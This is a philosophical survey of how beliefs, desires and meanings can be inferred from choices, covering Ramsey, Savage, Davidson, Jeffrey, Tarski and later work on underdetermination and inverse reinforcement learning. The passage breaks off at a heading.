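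Suppes illustrated the difference with a bread distributor who must order his loaves the evening before, without knowing whether it will rain. If he orders 700 loaves, he makes $21 whatever the weather. With 800 he makes $24 on a dry day and $19 on a wet one, and with 900 he makes $26.50 or $17. Suppes's main structure axiom requires a decision whose outcome is halfway between those of ordering 700 and 900 loaves, in both kinds of weather. If the distributor's utilities are proportional to his profits, that decision must make $23.75 on a dry day and $19 on a wet one. Ordering 800 loaves makes 25 cents too much on a dry day. Even if it made exactly the right amount, the axiom would then require a decision halfway between 700 and 800, and so on without end. Suppes was reluctant to call the man irrational for having too few decisions available, and preferred to say that the theory did not apply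 to the situation.

Still, if the distributor orders 800 loaves and maximises his expected profit, his credence in rain must be between about 0.56 and 0.6. With more options we could narrow this range, and the structure axioms guarantee enough options to narrow it to a single number. If an agent fails to satisfy these axioms, the only consequence may be that an interpreter cannot measure her attitudes exactly, so the failure is not a defect in her.

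Some structure axioms are more troubling because they require options that nobody could choose. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. Savage's theory and Suppes's both require the cook to have preferences about a decision that guarantees a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten, which is impossible. Suppes wrote that he could imagine no behavioural evidence that would persuade him someone had chosen such an option. He thought the best interpretation was that the cook was directly judging how good the outcome would be. Anyone who hopes to infer attitudes from choices alone therefore needs either a weaker theorem or more evidence.

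The rationality axioms are what make it possible to assign numbers at all. For someone with circular preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa, the utilities would have to satisfy

u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(cocoa) > u(tea),

so the utility of tea would have to be greater than itself. As Zilhão (2003), in *From Radical Translation to Radical Interpretation and Back*, points out, this rules out even an ordinal scale, which records only the order of the outcomes. Choosing the option with the highest expected utility then makes no sense.

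Other inconsistencies cause similar problems. If the agent's choices among one set of three outcomes imply a credence of 0.3 in rain and those among another set imply 0.5, no single credence explains both. Ramsey had to assume that this would not happen. Each choice, like the one about the umbrella, depends on several unknown quantities, and the interpreter can solve for them only if he can use a value inferred from one choice to interpret the next. The consistency requirements allow this.

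Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to anyone with even one circle of preferences, and real people have some. Ramsey knew that his psychological theory was only roughly true, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful even though it is false. In practice an interpreter would look for credences and utilities that fit most of an agent's choices, but the theorem does not determine how many exceptions to allow.

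Zilhão also objects that the method seems to assume what we want to test. To find out whether people maximise expected utility, we need to know their beliefs and desires, but the procedure for identifying these assumes that people maximise it. He is right that we cannot first measure credences and utilities and then check whether people maximise expected utility. But the rationality axioms are largely about preferences, so we can test many of them without knowing anyone's credences or utilities. Zilhão himself describes experiments in which people violate the axioms.

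### Whether the agent really has these credences

If an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom, the theorem shows that we can describe her as having certain credences and utilities, but not that she has them. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

Zynda replaces each credence P with b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in rain now has a degree of belief of 3.7 that it will rain and 7.3 that it will not. These add up to 11, whereas probabilities would add up to 1. To keep her choices the same, we also have to change her decision rule so that she weights each utility by b − 1. A gamble with a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it does not then scores 2.7 × 10 = 27. A guaranteed outcome with a utility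 of 3 scores 9 × 3 = 27, so she is still indifferent between them.

Ramsey's method does not rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* state explicitly that his definition of credence assumes an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Without this assumption, the test with the pencils shows only that E and its negation have equal weight for her, which would be 5.5 each on Zynda's scale.

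The natural reply is that Zynda has described the same beliefs on a different scale. Suppose we multiply every length in feet by 9 and add 1, so that a 2-foot rod measures 19 and a 3-foot rod measures 28. Joined end to end, they measure 46, which is one less than the sum of 19 and 28. Zynda's degrees of belief follow the same pattern. When p and q cannot both be true, his number for "p or q" is one less than the sum of his numbers for p and q. We would not call the new scale for lengths a rival theory of rods. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines when two descriptions of an agent are different psychological models and when they are notational variants. Zynda's example looks to me like a notational variant. If it is, what matters is whether the agent's degrees of belief add up as probabilities do on *some* scale.

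However, changing the scale does not answer every form of the objection. Suppose a woman would be no more surprised by rain than by dry weather, says that the chances are even, and responds to new evidence just as someone with a credence of 0.5 would. But when she acts, she habitually gives rain less weight, so all her choices fit a credence of 0.3. Ramsey's method gives 0.3. Her choices alone cannot refute the rival psychological hypothesis that her credence is 0.5 and she acts on it badly. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) makes the general point that representation theorems do not guarantee that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences match her degrees of belief.

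Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that defining credences and utilities by representation theorems is either inaccurate or uninteresting. If "credence" means ordinary confidence, the theorem may give the wrong number. We could instead stipulate that credence is whatever number the theorem gives, but then we would learn nothing about confidence. They also deny that the theorems can justify the claim that our credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Even if rational people must have preferences that fit a probability function, we would still need to show that this function describes what they believe.

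Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), imagine a Zen monk who has beliefs about the mountains in front of him but prefers no outcome to any other. The monk seems to have credences, but Ramsey's method cannot measure them because it needs a pair of outcomes of which he prefers one.

A defender of Ramsey can answer that a credence is a disposition, which someone can have without ever acting on it. Elliott finds in Ramsey an early form of *functionalism*, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". On this view, the monk's credences consist partly in how he would choose if he wanted something. This is plausible, although giving him desires might also change his opinions, and we would then be measuring the new ones.

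I think a better reply is to claim less for the theorem. The theorem about length shows how to assign numbers to rods on the assumption that they have lengths, which it does not prove. Similarly, an interpreter may have other reasons to think that someone has beliefs and desires, such as the way her attitudes respond to evidence and to one another, and he can use the theorem to work out which ones she has. He can still correct his answer in light of what she says and what surprises her. This reply suits the modest view, on which choices are evidence of attitudes. An interpretationist can accept it too, provided that the evidence includes more than choices.

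In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey stopped interpreting subjective probability psychologically and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, the 0.3 no longer measures a state of mind. But the interpreter still wants to know what the woman with the umbrella believes, so he cannot fully accept Ramsey's later view.

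He also has to describe the gambles to her. When he offers her "B if it rains, C if not", she must understand the offer, and he must know how she understands it. If she counts drizzle as rain and he does not, the 0.3 he calculated is her credence in a different proposition from the one he has in mind.

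## How meaning is added as a third unknown

Psychologists who test decision theory have to describe gambles in words. Davidson pointed out that their subjects are in effect choosing between sentences, and that the experimenter assumes each sentence means the same to both of them. Davidson added that experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption.

If the woman with the umbrella turns down a bet on rain, the reason may be how she understands "rain" rather than her credences or utilities. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson proposed to work out the three unknowns together: what the agent believes, what she wants and what her words mean. He returned to the theory in "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990).

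### Why meaning cannot come first

Some philosophers explain what a speaker means in terms of what he intends his hearers to believe. Davidson objected that an interpreter can't use such intentions to settle meanings first, because they are as subtle as meanings and as hard to identify. If an interpreter already knew that a stranger intended him to believe the coffee was ready, he would have little left to find out.

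In the 1970s Davidson started instead from the sentences a speaker holds true, and used the principle of charity to separate her beliefs from her meanings. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, say this requires assuming that she knows what she thinks, knows what she means, and is largely right about her surroundings.

Davidson came to think that knowing which sentences a speaker holds true gives an interpreter too little evidence. It does not show how strongly the speaker takes one sentence to support another, which is a large part of what an interpreter needs to know about a sentence such as "This metal is magnetic". Holding a sentence true is also not directly connected with action. A father who says "The ice is safe" may believe it, or he may want to calm his children, and we can't tell which without assuming something about his aims. A theory of meaning therefore needs degrees of belief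 and some account of desire. Decision theory supplies both, but only if the interpreter already knows what the options mean to the agent.

### Preferring one sentence true

The unified theory starts from a single kind of evidence, which is that an agent would rather have one sentence true than another. The interpreter might learn that a German speaker would rather have "Es regnet" true than "Es schneit" without knowing that either sentence is about the weather. Her preference depends on what the sentences mean to her, how much she values the situations they describe, and what else she thinks is likely if they are true.

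This preference is a relation between a person and two strings of words, and it holds however we describe them. If she prefers "Es regnet", and "Es regnet" is the sentence on the left-hand card, then she prefers the sentence on the left-hand card. Belief ascriptions do not work this way, as Pierre's opinions about London and Londres show. The interpreter can therefore record her preferences without first deciding what she thinks.

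Ramsey's method is no use here because it relies on gambles. A gamble ties a prize to an event, and an interpreter can't recognise a sentence as the offer of a gamble until he understands much of the language. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without gambles and assigns both credences and desirabilities to propositions. Davidson replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences.

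On Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of a sentence is the average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each. If P stands for credence and des for desirability, and the agent is certain that s and t are not both true but has some credence that one of them is, then

des(s or t) = (P(s)des(s) + P(t)des(t)) / (P(s) + P(t)).

Davidson's example is the sentence "The agent bets one dollar", where the bet pays five dollars if the next card is a club. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.1 that she bets and a club comes up, and 0.3 that she bets and it doesn't. If the first outcome has a desirability of 4 and the second −1, the desirability of betting is (0.1 × 4 − 0.3 × 1)/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. When she bets, she makes the sentence true without knowing what else will be true. The rule allows her to care about clubs for their own sake, so the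 interpreter does not need one of Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions.

### Finding the word for "not"

To use this rule, the interpreter must know which expressions mean "or" and "not". He can find them with *tautologies*, sentences that are true whatever happens, such as "It will rain or it won't".

A tautology such as "It will rain or it won't" can be true in two ways, with rain or without it. By Jeffrey's rule, its desirability is a weighted average of the desirabilities of rain and no rain, and an average cannot be higher than both numbers or lower than both. So no agent who fits the theory prefers both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, or a tautology to both of them. We can think of desirability as how welcome a piece of news would be. Nobody is pleased to hear that it will rain or it won't, and if it would be good news that it will rain, it can't also be good news that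 it won't.

Davidson turned this into a test for a connective called the Sheffer stroke, where "s|t" means "not both s and t". Logicians can use it to define all the other connectives that depend only on truth and falsity. For example, "s|s" means "not s", and "(s|t)|(s|t)" means "s and t". If we write v for "t|u", then "v|(v|v)" means "not both v and not-v", which is a tautology whatever t and u are.

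Now suppose the interpreter has found an expression that joins pairs of sentences, and assumes that the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. He writes it as "|" and looks for a pattern in the agent's preferences:

- Whenever she prefers s to v|(v|v), she likes v|(v|v) at least as much as s|s.
- Whenever she prefers v|(v|v) to s, she likes s|s at least as much as v|(v|v).

If the pattern holds for all her sentences, and s|s is not equally desirable for every s, then "|" must mean "not both". If it meant "and", s|s would be equivalent to s, and v|(v|v) to v. The first condition would then require that whenever she prefers s to v, she likes v at least as much as s, which is impossible. "Or" fails in the same way. If "|" meant "if … then", every sentence of the form s|s would be a tautology, so all such sentences would be equally desirable. If it meant "neither … nor", v|(v|v)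 would be a contradiction, and Davidson assumes that nobody can choose to make a contradiction true.

The interpreter can then look for the agent's everyday words. If adding an expression to a sentence s always gives a sentence exactly as desirable as s|s, that expression is her word for "not". He still does not know what any complete sentence means.

### From desirability to credence

Once he can recognise negations, the interpreter can work out credences. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of a tautology is

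P(s)des(s) + (1 − P(s))des(not-s).

Jeffrey sets this at 0, since an agent does not care whether a tautology is true. Solving for P(s) gives

P(s) = −des(not-s) / (des(s) − des(not-s)).

If s has a desirability of 3 and not-s has −1, the agent's credence in s is 1/(3 + 1), or 1/4. If not-s had a desirability of −9 instead, her credence in s would be 9/12, or 3/4. In the second case she already expected s, so learning that it was false would disappoint her much more.

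The interpreter starts with only a ranking of sentences, not with numbers such as 3 and −1, but the ranking is enough to compare credences. Suppose s and t are equally desirable, and both are more desirable than a tautology. If not-s and not-t are also equally desirable, the agent has the same credence in s and t. If she prefers not-s to not-t, she has less credence in s than in t. Given enough sentences, these comparisons yield a scale of credences, from which the desirabilities follow. Jeffrey's method fixes the numbers less tightly than Ramsey's, however.

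The formula is undefined for a sentence s she doesn't care about, because s and not-s both have desirability 0 and the fraction becomes 0/0. The interpreter can avoid this by combining s with a sentence t that matters to her and cannot be true together with s, such as "u and not-s" for some u she cares about. If t has desirability 3 and credence 1/4, and "s or t" has desirability 1, then 0.75/(P(s) + 0.25) = 1, so her credence in s is 1/2.

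### A theory of truth as a theory of meaning

The interpreter now knows how confident the agent is of each sentence and how much she wants it to be true, but not what any of the sentences mean. He cannot learn the meanings one at a time, because a language has infinitely many sentences. Davidson's *Truth and Meaning* (1967) starts from the widely accepted view that a theory of meaning must explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words.

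To do this, we need a rule for putting words together, because assigning each word a thing that it means gives us only a list. For "Theaetetus flies", the list would contain a man and the property of flying, but it would not tell us that the sentence says something about the man. Adding the relation between a thing and its properties only makes the list longer.

The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to give such rules for formal languages. From rules about the parts of a language, his method proves a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p" for every sentence s. Ludwig illustrates how this works with a fragment of French, including these rules:

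- "Marie" refers to Mary, and "Jean" refers to John.
- A name followed by "aime" and a second name is true if and only if the person the first name refers to loves the person the second refers to.
- "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.

The first two rules imply that "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if John loves Mary. With the third, they imply that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if it is not the case that John loves Mary. We can add "Ce n'est pas le cas que" as often as we like, so a few rules cover infinitely many sentences.

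Tarski assumed translation in order to define truth, and Davidson reversed this by taking truth for granted and using it to explain meaning. An obvious objection is that a correct statement of when a sentence is true may not tell us what it means. Since snow is white and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the German sentence does not mean that grass is green.

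The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of Davidson's reasons for rejecting a theory on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. First, such a theory must assign odd meanings to the words, for example by making "Schnee" refer to grass, so it will go wrong when a German points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee". Second, the theory's statements of truth conditions must be laws, which hold in other circumstances too. If snow were not white and grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, but the theory would count it as true.

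On a subtler rival theory, "weiss" would apply to white things provided that the earth moves. This theory would never be wrong about an actual utterance, so only Davidson's second answer excludes it. Even that answer does not exclude a theory with the condition "provided that seven is a prime number", because seven is necessarily prime. An interpreter would reject such a theory because nothing the speaker does calls for the extra condition, but this reason goes beyond whether the theory's results are true. On Lepore and Ludwig's reading, Davidson turned to radical interpretation after realising that a theory of truth could not by itself adequately account for meaning.

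### Matching sentences to the world

The interpreter starts constructing such a theory by finding the logical structure of the agent's language. An agent who holds true "a = b" and a sentence about a will usually also hold true the same sentence with b in place of a, whatever the rest of it means. The interpreter can use this pattern to find her expression for identity, and other patterns among the sentences she holds true to find words such as "every" and "some".

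Next the interpreter watches what changes the agent's credences. In Davidson's example, she regularly has a high credence in "The coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't. The interpreter tentatively adopts a theory on which her sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. He can treat "It is raining" and "My foot is sore" in the same way. Tenses and words such as "that" help especially because they connect a sentence with a particular occasion. But the theory must then state when a sentence is true for a given speaker at a given time.

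For sentences further from observation, he uses conditional credences. Her credence in s given t is her credence in "s and t" divided by her credence in t, and he can calculate it because he has already identified "and". If her credence in "This metal is magnetic" is much higher given "Iron filings stick to it", he learns what she counts as evidence of magnetism.

Conditional credences can also help distinguish a false belief from an unusual meaning. Davidson imagines a learner who says "That's a cow" of a bull. She may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may use "cow" for both. He suggests finding out how she uses "That's an udder". If her credence in "That's a cow" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 given "That has no udder", she probably means what we mean by "cow" and has not looked carefully. If it stays at 0.9, she may well use "cow" for bulls too.

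### Where the procedure breaks down

The agent must be a perfect logician. Most readers will have needed a moment to see that v|(v|v) is a tautology, and a speaker who ranks sentences before seeing this may break the pattern that identifies the connective. Davidson admits that the formal theory leaves no room for inconsistency, and that the interpreter must add a great deal of charity to apply it to a real person. The method therefore needs charity from the first step, not just when the interpreter starts to match sentences with the world.

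The theory also describes an agent at a single time. But to interpret "The coffee is ready", the interpreter must compare the agent's credences before and after the coffee is made. He would need two full rankings and would have to assume that her words kept the same meaning in between. Davidson acknowledged that the theory was static, and hoped that work by Jeffrey and Isaac Levi on how credences should change would help.

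Nobody has even one complete ranking. An interpreter would also need a way to tell, before he could talk to an agent, which of two sentences she prefers true, and Davidson did not supply one. He thought this was not much of a problem, because a wrong procedure would give results that make no sense. That gives us reason to think we would notice a wrong procedure, but not that we could find a right one.

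Davidson left open whether belief, desire and meaning are enough without intention, perception and the emotions, and whether a theory of truth can deal with everything people say. Reports of belief are difficult for such a theory. Lepore and Ludwig explain that "Galileo believed that the earth moves" can be true whether or not the earth moves, so we cannot treat "the earth moves" there as we would in "The earth is a planet and the earth moves".

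### Whether radical interpretation is possible

Davidson granted that linguists do not work like radical interpreters, since he wanted only to learn what makes thought and speech interpretable. But he claimed that the interpreter's limited evidence would be enough in principle, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore questioned this in "Is Radical Interpretation Possible?" (1993). If linguists succeed only because of what they already know about human languages and minds, their success gives us no reason to think that someone without that knowledge could succeed. In their book on holism, Fodor and Lepore also questioned Davidson's first answer about snow and grass. They argued that the odd theory fails because the word "Schnee" recurs in other sentences, so one can reject it without accepting that the meaning of each sentence depends on all the rest.

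Davidson could reply with the route from preferences to meanings, but this meets the objection only if each step works. The steps up to credences are fairly secure if the person being interpreted is a perfect logician and there are enough sentences, but the interpretation of words is much less secure.

Chomsky objected mainly to Davidson's claim that if a theory correctly describes an interpreter's competence, it adds nothing to say that some mechanism in the interpreter must correspond to the theory. Chomsky called this "utterly wrong-headed" from the standpoint of the natural sciences. Davidson replied that he had meant only a truism. He compared it to saying that if a pill puts people to sleep, we learn nothing more by hearing that something in it has the power to do so, though it would be very interesting to know how the pill works.

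Chomsky also thought Davidson ignored evidence that much of the syntax of human languages is innate. Davidson answered that children must still learn what the words of their own language mean, partly from what speakers do. Even if we were all born speaking English or Polish, he said, there would still be a question about how we understand one another and what determines the contents of our sentences.

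In Chomsky's account, as reported in *Chomsky 1992 (part 3)*, a set of course notes, we understand another person by first assuming that she has exactly the same internal language as we do, and then learning from experience where the two differ. This resembles the principle of charity, but Chomsky is describing how people's minds work. He also presumes that there is a fact about which information belongs to a speaker's vocabulary and which to her beliefs. If so, discoveries about the mind might settle whether the learner with the bull gives the word an odd meaning or has a false belief, but the radical interpreter is not allowed to use such discoveries.

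Lepore and Ludwig's objection is harder to answer because they accept the question as Davidson poses it. Piers Rawling, who wrote his dissertation under Davidson, reports that they think radical interpretation is impossible, and he agrees. They object that a speaker's behaviour, even including her dealings with the things around her, seems to leave the contents of her thoughts too unsettled. To answer them, Davidson would have to show that an interpreter can arrive at acceptably definite contents from the outside.

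This objection applies mainly to the last stage of the route. When the agent's credence in "The coffee is ready" rises, the machine has also clicked, the kitchen smells of coffee and a light has come on. Her sentence might be about any of these, and the interpreter chooses the coffee because that is what he would be talking about in her place.

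## What behaviour leaves undetermined

An interpreter goes beyond his evidence when he assigns credences and utilities, and again when he decides that a sentence is about the coffee and not about the click or the light. *Underdetermination* means that the evidence fits more than one ascription. *Indeterminacy* is the stronger claim that no further fact makes one of those ascriptions the right one. Whether underdetermination amounts to indeterminacy depends on how the rival ascriptions arise, and they arise in at least four ways.

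### Utilities that depend on the weather

The table gives two descriptions of the woman with the umbrella. In one she thinks rain is as likely as not, and in the other she thinks it is unlikely.

| Credence in rain | Take umbrella, rain | Take umbrella, dry | Leave umbrella, rain | Leave umbrella, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |

With a credence of 0.5, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and leaving it has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. With a credence of 0.2, taking it has 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 3, and leaving it has 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The numbers match because expected utility is a sum of products, each of them a credence multiplied by a utility. If we multiply the credence in a state s by a positive number k(s) and divide every utility in that state by the same number, the product does not change:

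P′(s) = k(s)P(s) and u′(s, x) = u(s, x)/k(s),

where x is what the agent gets. The new credences must still add up to 1. Here k is 0.4 for rain and 1.6 for dry weather.

A bet of five pounds on the weather seemed to separate credence from utility, as long as five pounds was worth the same to her in either weather. Suppose she is indifferent between getting the money if it rains and getting it if it stays dry. Perhaps her credence in rain is 0.5 and the money is worth 1 to her in either weather. Or perhaps her credence in rain is 0.2, and the money is worth 2.5 in the rain, when she might need a taxi, and 0.625 otherwise. In both cases, credence times utility is 0.5 for each bet, so she is indifferent. Treating five pounds in the rain and five pounds in the dry as different prizes allows for a difference in their utility but doesn't measure it.

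Savage's theorem yields unique credences only because it excludes such cases. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the uniqueness to an implicit assumption that an act with the same prize in every state also has the same utility in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, point out that the credences are therefore unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant prize. For example, suppose the pound will be worth either $1.50 or $1 next month, and a trader is indifferent between getting £100 if the pound is worth $1.50 and getting £100 if it is worth $1. If a pound has the same utility for her in both cases, her credence in the higher rate is 0.5. But the prizes are also worth $150 and $100. If a dollar has the same utility for her in both cases instead, her credence in the higher rate is 0.4, because 0.4 × 150 = 0.6 × 100.

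Ramsey's method avoids the problem for rain by including the weather in the prizes. But it makes a similar assumption about the pencils in the drawer. The agent's choices also fit a credence of 0.2 that the number of pencils is even, if she values every prize four times as much in that case. Her choices among the gambles do not rule out this implausible interpretation. The interpreter rejects it because of what he already thinks people care about.

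Schervish and colleagues prove that one can recover utilities that vary with the state if the agent also ranks hypothetical options in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. In the umbrella case, the interpreter might ask the woman to compare rain with an umbrella and dry weather without one, each for certain. If the first row of the table describes her, she is indifferent, because both have a utility of 4. If the second row does, she prefers rain with an umbrella, which has a utility of 10, to dry weather without one, which has a utility of 2.5. She cannot choose the weather, so the interpreter must again rely on what she says she would choose.

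In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that preferences of this kind fit many probability distributions, and they give a reason from economic theory for treating one of them as the agent's subjective probabilities. That may be a good convention for economists, but someone who wants to know whether the woman expects rain needs a reason to think that this distribution matches her actual opinion.

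### A second kind of slack in Jeffrey's theory

Davidson's unified theory relies on Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which needs no constant prizes. It leaves credences open for a different reason. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, whose representation theorem supports the theory, allowed for a transformation that changes credences and desirabilities together. In its general form it uses four numbers a, b, c and d:

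P′(s) = P(s)(c des(s) + d) and des′(s) = (a des(s) + b)/(c des(s) + d).

The quantity ad − bc must be positive, c des(s) + d must be positive for every sentence s in which the agent has some credence, and it must equal 1 for a tautology. If we give tautologies a desirability of 0, as Jeffrey does, and keep a convenient unit, the formulas reduce to

P′(s) = P(s)(1 + c des(s)) and des′(s) = des(s)/(1 + c des(s)).

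Suppose a sentence s has a credence of 0.25 and a desirability of 3, and its negation has a desirability of −1. If c is 0.2, the credence of s becomes 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. The desirability of s becomes 3/1.6 = 1.875, and that of not-s becomes −1/0.8 = −1.25. The tautology "s or not-s" still has a desirability of 0, since 0.4 × 1.875 − 0.6 × 1.25 = 0. The ranking of all other sentences also stays the same, because des/(1 + c des) increases with des. An interpreter using Davidson's formula for credence would get 0.25 or 0.4 depending on which set of desirabilities he started with, and the agent's preferences fit both.

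If s is the best thing that could be true and not-s is the worst, c can take any value between −1/3 and 1. The same preferences then fit every credence in s between 0 and 1.

The agent's preferences fix her credences uniquely if her desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, so that for any number, some sentence has a higher desirability and another has a lower one. Any value of c other than 0 then gives some sentence a negative credence. When c is 0.2, for example, a sentence with a desirability of −10 would get one. If desirabilities are bounded on one side only, more than one set of credences can still fit her preferences. Few people's desires are obviously unbounded, though, and it would be odd if someone had definite credences only because she could rank some prospect above, and another below, any given prospect. An interpreter could instead collect evidence about which of two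 sentences the agent is more confident of. But then her preferences would no longer be the only basic evidence, and relying on them alone was the attraction of Davidson's theory.

### Changing what words mean and refer to

An interpreter can also make one change to compensate for another. In an example of Davidson's, a speaker often says that emeralds are "blue". Her interpreter can suppose either that she means green by "blue" and rightly believes that emeralds are green, or that she means blue and wrongly believes that they are blue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that nothing in the world determines which is correct, and that the interpreter need only be consistent in his choice. More evidence often helps, as it did with the learner who called a bull a cow. If the speaker also calls grass "blue" and the sky "green", the difference is almost certainly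 in what she means by the words. But an interpreter determined to credit her with false beliefs can also reinterpret her words for grass and sky.

Other reinterpretations leave the truth of every sentence unchanged. Quine's linguist could translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", and the man would assent on the same occasions, because whenever a rabbit is present, so is an attached part of a rabbit. She might test this by pointing to the ear and then the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If he says yes, he seems to mean the whole animal. Quine answered that the test assumes a translation of "is the same as". If those words mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the man should say yes even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. Gareth Evans and Fodor tried to strengthen the test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine's view that one can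 always find a compensating translation.

Davidson described a more systematic version. Suppose "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of the areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true if and only if the area 100 miles south of Rome is 100 miles south of a city in Italy, which is so exactly when Rome is a city in Italy. An interpreter who shifted the reference of every name this way and adjusted every predicate to match would never assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

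### Agents who may act badly

So far we have assumed that the agent acts sensibly on her beliefs and desires. People often do not, and an interpreter who allows for mistakes must also work out what mistakes she makes. Researchers face this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the part of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's desires from her behaviour. They describe her behaviour as a *policy*, which specifies what she does in each situation, and her desires as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each act in each situation.

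Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a *planner*, a function that turns desires into behaviour and includes all of the agent's skill and bias. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the agent wants. So if nothing is known about how well the woman pursues her goals, her behaviour doesn't rule out any goal. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

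The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation could be:

- The woman wants nothing, and her planner just produces her actual behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always does what she most wants at that moment.
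- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always does what she least wants.

The absurd explanations are simple because any complete explanation of the woman's behaviour is enough to work out the behaviour, by applying the planner to the goal. Once we have a program for the behaviour, a few more lines turn it into any of the absurd explanations. An even simpler trick is to reverse a sensible explanation. If the woman wants to stay dry and plans accordingly, her behaviour also fits the hypothesis that she wants to get wet and plans as badly as possible. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

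A program's length depends on the programming language, so these results assume a language in which the extra steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this argument as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. But the reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the woman wants to be wet or dry.

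If we assume that the agent is rational, we can infer much more, although not everything. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for a whole family of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′)p(s′|s, a) − h(s).

Here r(s, a) is the reward for act a in situation s, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the act leads to situation s′, and β measures how much the agent cares about the future. The function h can assign any number to each situation. Suppose β is 1 and a man can walk to work through a park or along the main road. On one account he wants only to arrive early. On another he also gains 10 when he turns onto the park path and loses 10 when he leaves the park. As long as the path leads through the park, the gain and the loss cancel, and he behaves the same way on both accounts. *A Lecture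 Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data about the same behaviour removes this ambiguity.

If the council closes the park and diverts the path straight to the man's office, then on the second account he can gain the 10 without losing it again, so he might take the path even when it is slower. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same but can lead to wrong predictions in a new one. Observing behaviour in a new environment can also reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant.

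These results usually assume we know what the agent expects her acts to lead to. Skalse and Abate show that even a small error about this, or about how much she discounts the future, can badly distort the desires we infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's picture of the world as unknown too, and finds that behaviour only partly identifies it. In favourable cases, knowing the agent's desires helps us infer her beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affected their chances. The researchers could reasonably assume that the server wanted to win the game, and they also restricted the form his beliefs could take.

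An agent who is still learning is harder to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always acting optimally shrinks towards zero. Without further assumptions, an observer can infer which act such an agent most prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. The observer might intervene to test a mistaken belief, for instance by making the agent's favourite option fail repeatedly. In the models of *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), this test requires more failures when the agent's initial belief is stronger.

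None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because each result depends on an assumption about how the agent turns desires into acts. A woman who wanted to get wet but always planned badly would plan badly in every environment, so observing her in more environments would not by itself show what she wanted.

### Whether there is a fact to be found

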